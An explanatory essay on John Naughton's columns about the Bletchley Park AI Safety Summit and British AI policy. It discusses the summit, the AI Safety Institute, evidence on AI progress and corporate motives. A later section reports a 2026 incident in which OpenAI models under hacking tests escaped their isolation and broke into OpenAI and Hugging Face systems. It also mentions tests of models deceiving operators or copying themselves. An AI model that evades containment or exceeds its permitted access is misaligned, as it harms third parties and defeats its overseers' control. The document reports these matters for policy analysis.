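# John Naughton on the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and British AI policy

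## John Naughton and the Bletchley Park summit of 2023

John Naughton writes a technology column for the Observer, a British weekly newspaper. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park, the country house where Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked during the Second World War. In his column that Sunday, Naughton argued that the government had picked the wrong problem, telling Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, that the danger lay with the corporations that control AI. He repeated the criticism when a Labour government drew up its own AI strategy. The disagreement raises the questions of what a government should fear from AI and whether it can govern the technology while depending on the companies that build it.

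### The columnist

Besides writing the column, Naughton heads the board that advises Cambridge University's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, according to the author's note under *Cringing before the tech giants* (2025), his Guardian column on Labour's plans. He also keeps a blog, Memex 1.1, and emails it out on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. A typical entry has a photograph, a quotation, some music and an essay he recommends, and often includes the opening of his latest column with a link to the rest.

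Naughton uses the kinds of products he writes about. Naughton (2026), in *Friday 6 March, 2026*, mentioned that he uses an iPad almost every day and has paid for Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, almost since it came out. But he is bothered by corporate power and by how readily public bodies give way to it. When the judge in an American competition case against Google let the company black out its revenue figures, Naughton (2023), in *Monday 13 November, 2023*, put this down to "the deference shown to corporations by every establishment agency".

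The Observer changed owners while he was writing about these matters. In January 2025 his column still appeared on the website of the Guardian, then the Observer's sister paper. By July 2026 the Observer had left the Guardian group, and its website listed Tortoise Media, another British news company, as the publisher.

### Sunak's AI policy in 2023

Sunak's government had little interest in new AI rules at the start of 2023. In March it published a white paper proposing to split responsibility for AI among existing regulators. In a New Statesman article of 29 March, *There is no chance the government will regulate AI*, Dunn described the plan as "light-touch regulation of a technology our politicians do not understand".

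In April Sunak and his technology secretary announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, which they later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on very broad data so that it can be used for many different purposes. Besides working on safety, the taskforce was supposed to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own abilities in the field.

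Extreme risks became prominent in May. On the 24th, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were building some of the most capable models. Rappler, citing their joint statement, reported that they discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", as well as voluntary safety measures that the companies were considering. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It is hard to tell how much the meeting changed Sunak's mind, since he had set up the taskforce a month earlier.

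By early June Sunak was in Washington, where, according to UnHerd (2023), he wanted President Joe Biden to back a global AI watchdog in London, modelled on the nuclear one. His office had already announced an international conference. That summer he spoke of making Britain the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit* quoted the phrase when the delegates arrived.

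Sunak (2023) gave the fullest account of his policy in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October at the Royal Society in London. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help criminals with fraud and cyber-attacks. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity might lose control of AI completely. He quoted a statement in which hundreds of experts had ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this now and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because of the scale of the possible harm and because many of the biggest developers were giving the warning themselves.

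Sunak said the government would not "rush to regulate" AI. He called this a point of principle, because his government favoured innovation, and asked how Parliament could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute so that the state could first learn to test the models itself. Until then only their developers had tested them, and he said the companies should not be "marking their own homework". The rest of the speech was largely about growth. Sunak argued that leading the world in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment, and he listed the public money he was putting in, including almost £1 billion for a supercomputer.

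### The guests and the Declaration

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to plan the summit, wanted to keep it small and wrote that about 100 people would attend. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported a rough split between cabinet ministers, company heads, and academics and campaigners. The official guest list, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names institutions rather than people. It has 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, 27 governments besides Britain's, and seven multilateral organisations such as the United Nations and the OECD.

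The civil-society guests held quite different views. They included the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which work on catastrophic risk, and the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which study the power of technology companies and the harm that AI already does. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that 20 of the 40 industry guests had their headquarters in the United States. Only 16 of the 40 were start-ups or young growing firms, and most of those were relatively old and large.

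On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). China and the United States both signed. New Zealand was on the guest list but did not join until October 2024.

The Declaration's central term is "frontier AI", which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The signatories extended it slightly to include specialised systems that could do comparable harm. Under their definition, a model is at the frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, so the threshold moves with the technology. British officials conceded elsewhere that the term was contested.

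The signatories dealt with present risks first, listing fairness, bias, privacy, transparency, accountability and deceptive content among the issues they called "critically important". They then warned that people might misuse frontier models on purpose, or that the models might fail to do what humans intend. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

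The declaration's closing agenda is narrower than its list of worries. It covers only frontier risk, and calls for a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and for policies in each country to deal with them, which could differ with national circumstances. For harms such as bias, the signatories welcomed existing work in other international bodies. The declaration does not mention how few companies own the technology. It also places no binding duty on the signatories; in a typical clause, they "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities.

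The delegates had not all agreed on this order of priorities. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a written statement of 9 November, Sunak's ministers reported "a range of views" about which risks should come first. They said participants had also noted that work on frontier AI did not rule out work on existing harms.

### The testing agreement

A smaller group met on the second day, made up of ten countries, the European Union and the leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Neither China nor the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent took part in the group's agreement, though both companies were on the summit's guest list.

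According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants accepted that new models need rigorous risk assessment before and after release. Developers would remain responsible for testing. Governments recognised an increasing role in making sure that outsiders also tested the models, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. They planned to share results where they could do so safely.

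Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a "landmark agreement" and said that the companies had agreed to deepen the access that Britain already had to their models. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. The statement's wording suggests that it was voluntary, since it uses words such as "recognised" and "acknowledged" and sets no penalty for a company that withholds its model. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reported the same evening that, according to Sunak, "binding requirements" would probably be necessary in time, but it was better for now to move quickly without laws.

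The American government was already doing more. Two days before the summit opened, Biden signed an executive order telling federal agencies to draw up standards for the use of AI in fields from housing to national security. Vice-President Kamala Harris stressed this more hands-on approach in a speech at the US embassy in London during the summit, as Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported.

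The countries at the summit also agreed that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, should lead a report on the state of the science, with expert advisers from those countries. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute opened on the summit's last day. It made the taskforce permanent, keeping its research team and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The taskforce's other work, on public services and British capability, went to the technology department. Ministers promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

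Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, in the words of the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It would test advanced models, do research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The first tests were to cover four areas:

- help that a model might give to criminals or to people seeking weapons
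- effects on society, such as manipulation, bias and damage to trust in institutions
- the strength of a model's safeguards against misuse
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

Extreme risk was thus one item among several, which is relevant to the criticism that followed. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, even warned in her foreword that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", although none of the four areas dealt with that.

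It was clear from the start that the institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or be responsible for decisions to release one. Its tests depended on access to developers' models, and ministers could only say that they would seek it. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and senior figures from Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all praised the institute in the UK government's press release for the opening, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

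### Sunak's conversation with Elon Musk

On the Thursday evening, after the summit had closed, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk, the owner of Tesla, SpaceX and the social network X, in front of an invited audience. Musk's new AI company, xAI, had taken part in the summit and joined the testing agreement that day. According to the London Review of Books' *Llamas, Pizzas, Mandolins*, Sunak asked what AI would do to jobs and tried to steer Musk towards a reassuring answer. Musk replied that AI would be smarter than the smartest human and that no one would need to work. Naughton found it telling that a prime minister would interview a "tech lord", and had complained about it on his blog on the summit's first day.

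### Naughton's columns on AI policy

Naughton was writing columns on the politics of AI by May 2023 at the latest, the month Sunak met the heads of the AI laboratories. "Artists may make AI firms pay a high price for their software's 'creativity'", published on 29 October, three days before the summit, is about companies that train image generators on copyrighted pictures without permission. His column on the summit, "AI is not the problem, prime minister – the corporations that control it are", appeared on 5 November.

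Naughton's next major column on British policy, "Cringing before the tech giants is no way to make Britain an AI superpower", appeared on 19 January 2025. Keir Starmer, by then prime minister, had just accepted all 50 points of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for British AI by Matt Clifford, who had helped to plan the summit. Naughton thought much of the plan was sensible but found the government's manner towards the tech companies servile.

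In a column of 20 February 2026, "The Intention economy", Naughton wrote about a possible market in data on what people intend to buy or how they intend to vote. He returned to the subject of government on 3 July with *The six principles of AI* (Naughton, 2026). In it he drafted a king's speech, the address in which the monarch reads out a government's plans, for Andy Burnham, the Labour politician who then looked set to replace Starmer.

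## Naughton's argument that the summit served the technology companies

In his column on the summit, "AI is not the problem, prime minister – the corporations that control it are", Naughton wrote that Joe Biden's executive order on AI had upstaged Sunak. But he detected "a whiff of moral panic" in both the order and the summit. A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the threat, which creates pressure to act. Naughton traced this one to the beliefs that AI is advancing at unprecedented speed and that it is out of control. He answered the second belief in his title by saying that corporations control AI.

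Naughton then asked who gains from alarm about AI, and named the media, governments and the large companies that already dominate the AI market. Alarm gives the media stories, and governments can respond to it by holding a summit or issuing an order. The charge against the companies is more serious because they were helping to shape the policy. He concluded that democracies should rein them in.

### What the incumbents stood to gain

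Naughton had worked out much of this in May 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that he wanted a new agency to license any AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take licences away. Wheeler (2023) quoted his words a month later as part of a growing "drum beat" of such calls from AI executives.

In "When the tech boys start asking for new regulations, you know something's up", Naughton offered two explanations. OpenAI might want regulation to lock in its lead, since regulation has often strengthened companies that were already dominant. Or Altman might believe the industry was running out of control and be asking for help. Naughton allowed that both could be true. He also suspected that companies making such appeals generally wanted a large part in drafting the rules, which they justified by saying that governments did not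 understand the technology.

The idea that Altman was asking for help fits badly with Naughton's later column. In May Naughton thought the head of OpenAI might actually fear that AI was out of control, but by November he was treating that belief as part of a panic.

Naughton quoted Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, to support the claim that AI was not moving unusually fast. Sinofsky (2023), in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, also described how regulatory capture might work, where a policy comes to serve the industry it is meant to govern. Biden's order singled out models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Sinofsky suspected, though he admitted he was guessing, that the number came from the people who had testified before Congress, and that they had suggested it because it would not interfere with their own plans.

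Naughton's other points are less speculative. He counted 29 senior officials with a role in overseeing AI under the order, and argued that only the largest companies could deal with so many. He thought the incumbents also wanted to thwart open-source models, whose code anyone can use. He compared the incumbents to IBM, which he was sure would have been happy to advise the government on regulating databases or the personal computer.

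Sinofsky and Naughton agree that a licensing scheme would suit the incumbents, but they disagree about what governments should do. Sinofsky wanted governments to leave AI alone until real problems appeared, and he argued that existing laws already covered its uses. He still argued against new rules in July 2026, in Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini's *Steven Sinofsky* (2026), a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z. Naughton wants governments to do much more about the companies.

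### The press

Naughton's complaint about the media goes back to a 2018 study, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, which analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. He set out the findings in a blog post, *How our view of AI is skewed by industry hype*, calling the study "a terrific piece of work". In January 2019 he wrote a column about it, "Don't believe the hype: the media are unwittingly selling us an AI fantasy".

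Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times as many as relied on government sources and nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. Journalists often presented AI as a competent solution to public problems, from cancer to renewable energy, and rarely asked whether it was the best one.

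These numbers do not really support the November column. Brennen and Nielsen found reporters too ready to believe in AI's benefits, whereas Naughton was now accusing the media of profiting from fear of it. The study also predates ChatGPT by four years. The Reuters Institute's later article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* still described the coverage as industry-led and "generally positive, even uncritical". Perhaps a reporter who repeats a company's promises will repeat its warnings just as readily, which would connect Naughton's two columns, but the 2018 study did not test this.

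### Critics who agreed

More than 100 organisations and individuals made similar criticisms in an open letter to Sunak just before the summit opened. The Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, coordinated the letter. The signatories objected that the event was closed, gave big technology companies too much influence, spent too much time on speculation about remote dangers, and marginalised the workers and communities whom AI was already affecting. The guest list did include some of the industry's critics, such as the AI Now Institute, so the complaint is fairer as a criticism of the summit's balance than as a claim that critics were shut out entirely.

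Georg Riekeles of the European Policy Centre and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute made almost the same argument as Naughton, that AI would not be safe until governments reined in big tech. Other critics objected to the aim of aligning AI with "human values" and asked who would define those values when people disagree.

*The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park Asked the Wrong Questions* (2023), an editorial in the International Journal of Social Quality, judged the summit similarly but was more pessimistic about regulation. It argued that regulation may worsen the imbalance between very large corporations and their smaller competitors, because only the large ones can afford the lawyers to evade or bend new rules. This is a problem for Naughton as much as for Sunak, because calling for more rules is not enough if incumbents can turn them to their advantage.

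One answer is to choose measures that companies would find hard to turn to their own advantage. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, calls for competition law to be strongly enforced, profits to be adequately taxed, and companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI. It opposes slowing the technology down. A big company can accept a licensing scheme that keeps out its rivals, but it is harder to see how it would benefit from a competition case against itself.

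### How fast AI has advanced

The alarm is a moral panic only if the danger is smaller than people think, and knowing who profits does not show how large the danger is. Naughton therefore needed to be right about the two beliefs behind the panic, and he relied on Sinofsky for the one about speed.

Sinofsky had written that, however fast AI was advancing, it was not matching the exponential rates once seen in microprocessors, data storage or the early web. He also doubted that anyone had "a reliable measure of AI capabilities", let alone of how quickly they were changing.

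His point about measurement was fair in 2023. The best-known measure since then comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and first published results from this measure in 2025. Its researchers give models a large set of tasks that people have also completed, and rate each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time.

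METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3 times a year. It later revised this for recent models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the doubling time for models released in 2025 was about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. Both rates are much faster than Moore's law, one of the standards Sinofsky chose, which describes a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The comparison is loose, since an hour of human work is a very different unit from a transistor.

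Progress in mathematics has been just as quick. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version 14 months later, in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

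Sinofsky's doubts about measurement have held up better, though for a different reason. He thought AI was too immature to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that capabilities are now also "getting harder to measure". They had to add more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

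The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The fastest gains have come in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and it is unclear how far they carry over to work that depends on judgment.

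#### The dispute about 2026

More recent evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed that developers adopt the measure as a shared basis for safety standards.

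Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Until early 2026 the loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster.

A sudden bend in one company's curve could be a one-time catch-up that nobody should project forward. In a comment, *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, two years of ordinary research would have taken effect all at once. gw did not claim to know that this was true, but said METR should have considered it.

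Pretraining is also only part of the process. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that the loss does not depend on the later training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Two broad indices of what finished models can do show no matching break in their trend. METR has suggested that the gap might arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, but the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis.

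Measures similarly differed on an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found it on most of its measures but not on one built from WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

It is uncertain whether progress sped up again in 2026, but it is much harder to dispute that progress has been very fast since 2023. On this point, the people whom Naughton suspected of panic were closer to the truth than Sinofsky was. Fast progress gives a government less time to find out whether a technology is dangerous, though speed alone does not make it so.

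The companies, however, control much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the conclusion properly, which leaves the company with the sort of power that Naughton was complaining about.

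### Whether AI is out of control

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and described its new precautions that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had already strengthened its security after an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but that the improvements had not been enough.

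The Hugging Face attack was the more serious of the two incidents. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

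This counts against the claim that fear of losing control was merely a panic. The delegates at Bletchley had worried that frontier models might fail to do what humans intend, and models had now failed in this way at one of the companies that had joined the summit's testing agreement. These failures were still a long way from extinction, but a government that started preparing for them in 2023 would not have been wasting its time.

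The episode also gives Naughton's argument some support. OpenAI built the models, ran the tests, and decided to pause and when to resume. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and says that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These may well be good precautions, but OpenAI set them for itself, and the harm had already reached another company's systems.

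"Out of control" can mean that a developer cannot contain its model, or that the public cannot control the developer. Sunak's supporters were right to take the first problem seriously. The pause also supports Naughton's view that a few corporations make decisions of great public importance. But it suggests that he was wrong to treat worrying about corporate power as an alternative to worrying about the technology, because OpenAI's power matters more if its models can break into other people's computers.

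### What a motive can prove

Altman's record seems at first to support Naughton. Two years after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, he returned to Congress and, Fortune (2025) reported, stressed the importance of not letting ill-considered regulation slow American AI. The hearing was largely about beating China. Altman said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to a report quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. He was lukewarm even about government standards, saying, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

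OpenAI changed its position again after the Hugging Face attack, when it urged governments to act quickly and asked them to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release.

A cynical explanation of these reversals may be correct: OpenAI wanted rules when it expected to help write them, opposed them when Washington was unwilling to impose any, and supported them again after an embarrassing incident. But this explanation fits support for regulation and opposition to it equally well, so it predicts neither. Altman could also have changed his mind or been responding to competition from China. His reversals show that his public statements are a poor guide to what OpenAI will support in two years' time, but they do not reveal what he believed in 2023.

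The motive also doesn't fit many of the people giving the warning. Yoshua Bengio, whom the summit's participants chose to lead their scientific report, is a university researcher. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern machine learning, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model. It is hard to see how OpenAI would have profited from such a pause. There is also a financial motive on the other side of the argument, since a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups has good reason to welcome Sinofsky's case against regulation.

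Even if all the warnings came from people with something to sell, that would not make them false. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, and houses still burn down. What an interest does is reduce the weight of the testimony. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

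Suppose an AI company would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, because warnings impress regulators. The warning is then equally likely in both cases, so it should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the danger. To judge the danger, the listener needs other evidence, such as METR's measurements or what happened to Hugging Face.

Naughton's argument does weaken one part of Sunak's case. In his Royal Society speech, Sunak cited warnings of the danger from many of the biggest developers as a reason to act. If those developers also stood to gain from the policy, their warnings were weak support for it, and the government needed evidence of its own. The same caution applies to a company's reassurances. Altman had as much at stake in 2025, when he told senators that compulsory vetting would be a disaster, as in 2023, when he asked for a licensing agency.

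## The case for the summit and the record of the AI Safety Institute

Naughton's suspicion of the companies does not settle whether the summit did any good. Its defenders thought it had, though some shared his worries. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, argued their case in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*.

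Martin compared AI with the internet, whose designers had not expected people to abuse it. Governments and companies held no early meeting about the danger, and the public now suffers cyber-attacks as a result. He saw Bletchley as a chance to start earlier with AI. He admitted that the Declaration and the testing agreement contained little detail, and thought "conference" would have been a better word than "summit". But he believed the alternative was no meeting at all. He gave Sunak particular credit for inviting China, because global rules would mean little unless China signed them.

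Martin also had a reply to the charge, which Naughton made too, that Biden's executive order had upstaged Sunak. He suggested that the summit may have given Washington a deadline, so that a smaller country had pushed a superpower into acting. This is possible, but he had little evidence for it beyond the timing.

In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Matthew Gill judged the summit by its concrete results, such as the testing agreement and the new institute. He wrote that two weeks earlier these would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. But he found Sunak's conversation with Musk "oddly deferential" and thought governments were still trying to catch up.

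Calum Chace, who writes about the future of AI, thought the summit's legacy was that political leaders now discussed existential risk in public. He was not quite right to think that no national leader had raised it before that autumn, since Sunak's joint statement with the AI companies had mentioned "existential threats" in May. Chace found laughable the idea that technology executives talked about extinction to distract people from present harms. Dan Milmo reported in the Guardian that Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, also defended the summit.

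*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the Declaration a jumble of platitudes. It pointed out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had already adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. But the United States was not a member of UNESCO that year, so the better precedent is the G20's non-binding AI principles of 2019, which both the United States and China supported. The Declaration was new in that both governments signed a warning of catastrophic harm.

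### What became of the plans and the declarations

Naughton contrasted Biden's "tangible plans" with Sunak's "declarations". The Lowy Institute also expected more from Biden's executive order and the European Union's legislation than from Bletchley. This was a fair judgement in November 2023, since the order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

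Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The British institute has survived two changes of prime minister and a change of governing party. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia by The Star, reported in May that Trump's officials were considering rules somewhat similar to the British approach for vetting models.

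Naughton was right about which document contained more, but the order turned out to be easier to undo. The institute has little more formal protection. It is part of a government department, and a prime minister who disliked it could close it, though none has wanted to so far.

The later summits have been a weaker legacy. At Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that many had done so by the Paris summit of February 2025, but that the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu had not. At Paris, France announced €109 billion of AI investment and the EU pledged €200 billion. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement, and Transformer called the event an "embarrassing failure".

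Martin valued Bletchley partly because regular meetings give officials deadlines. The meetings have continued, but without "safety" in their names. France held the AI Action Summit, and India held the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Bengio's report has kept closer to its original purpose, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

### Whether extreme risk crowded out present harms

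Governments have limited attention, so a summit about remote dangers could in principle have left less of it for the victims of present ones. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in October 2023 that stressing hypothetical harms would divert money and legislators' time. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, made a similar complaint around the time of the summit. Clegg's complaint doesn't fit Naughton's account very well, since Meta, an incumbent, was playing down the remote dangers.

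Martin was also worried about it. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. He feared that AI policy might repeat the mistake.

The summit's programme partly supports the complaint. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, thought the agenda reached beyond frontier risks, and it did, but not far. The organisers had meant to leave bias and job losses mainly to other bodies.

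The effect is harder to find outside Bletchley. Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the largest models. In August 2023, months after the risk of extinction from AI had become a news story, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. Google searches for leading critics of AI's present harms mostly held steady or rose.

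The search data also allow a rough test of whether interest in existential risk lowers interest in other topics, controlling for interest in AI generally. In data starting in January 2022, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount. The test is weak because something else could have affected both sets of searches. A few months of searches and grants are also weak evidence of what ministers were thinking.

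Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a better test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

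So the public can apparently worry about both. But the staff of a government department have to choose what to work on, and the institute's own history is more informative about that choice.

### The new name

When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the body would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been part of one of the institute's four original areas of testing. Transformer, citing Politico, reported that the institute had also changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" on its website and removed references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. The stated reason for testing models changed from "public accountability" to keeping the public "safe and secure".

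Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it still took seriously the risk of losing control of very advanced systems. Transformer thought the change focused the institute on catastrophic risk and approved, arguing that combining AI ethics with safety had made it harder to act on either extreme risks or their politics. But it attributed the timing mostly to the American election and a British wish to please Trump.

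This is the clearest case of present harms losing priority, but it is weaker evidence that fear of extinction was the cause, since Trump's victory explains the timing better. The institute has not dropped social questions altogether, and has since published research on how well chatbots can change people's political opinions.

On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. The state was now a possible customer of a company whose models it tested. In a statement from the AI Now Institute (2025), its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, raised concerns about the renamed institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. She warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready, and said that safety evaluation had to be insulated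 from partnerships with industry. The statement did not mention the Anthropic agreement, but her objection to industry partnerships applies to it.

Ayesha Bhatti objected from the other side in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*. Her employer, the Center for Data Innovation, wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help people use AI.

### What the testers have found

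By May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. According to The Star, it had £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. The sums may cover different periods, but the British institute is clearly larger. Except for senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000, and many turned down far higher pay from AI companies. After joining, Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, and the company's value has since risen enormously.

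The institute's staff have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested, and they report weaknesses to the developers, who can then fix them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out. Other countries' institutes also use its free testing software, Inspect.

The institute summarised its results in its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025. Models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the testers saw a model succeed for the first time at tasks that usually require ten years of experience. Between 2023 and 2025, models' success rate in tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60%. These tests were simplified, so the result doesn't mean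 that a model could spread on its own in the real world.

The institute's more recent work has been of immediate use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it would not release to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement. CEPA, an American foreign-policy think tank, summarised them as a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Security experts cited the findings widely and did not have to rely on Anthropic's word, which was Sunak's reason for wanting a state tester.

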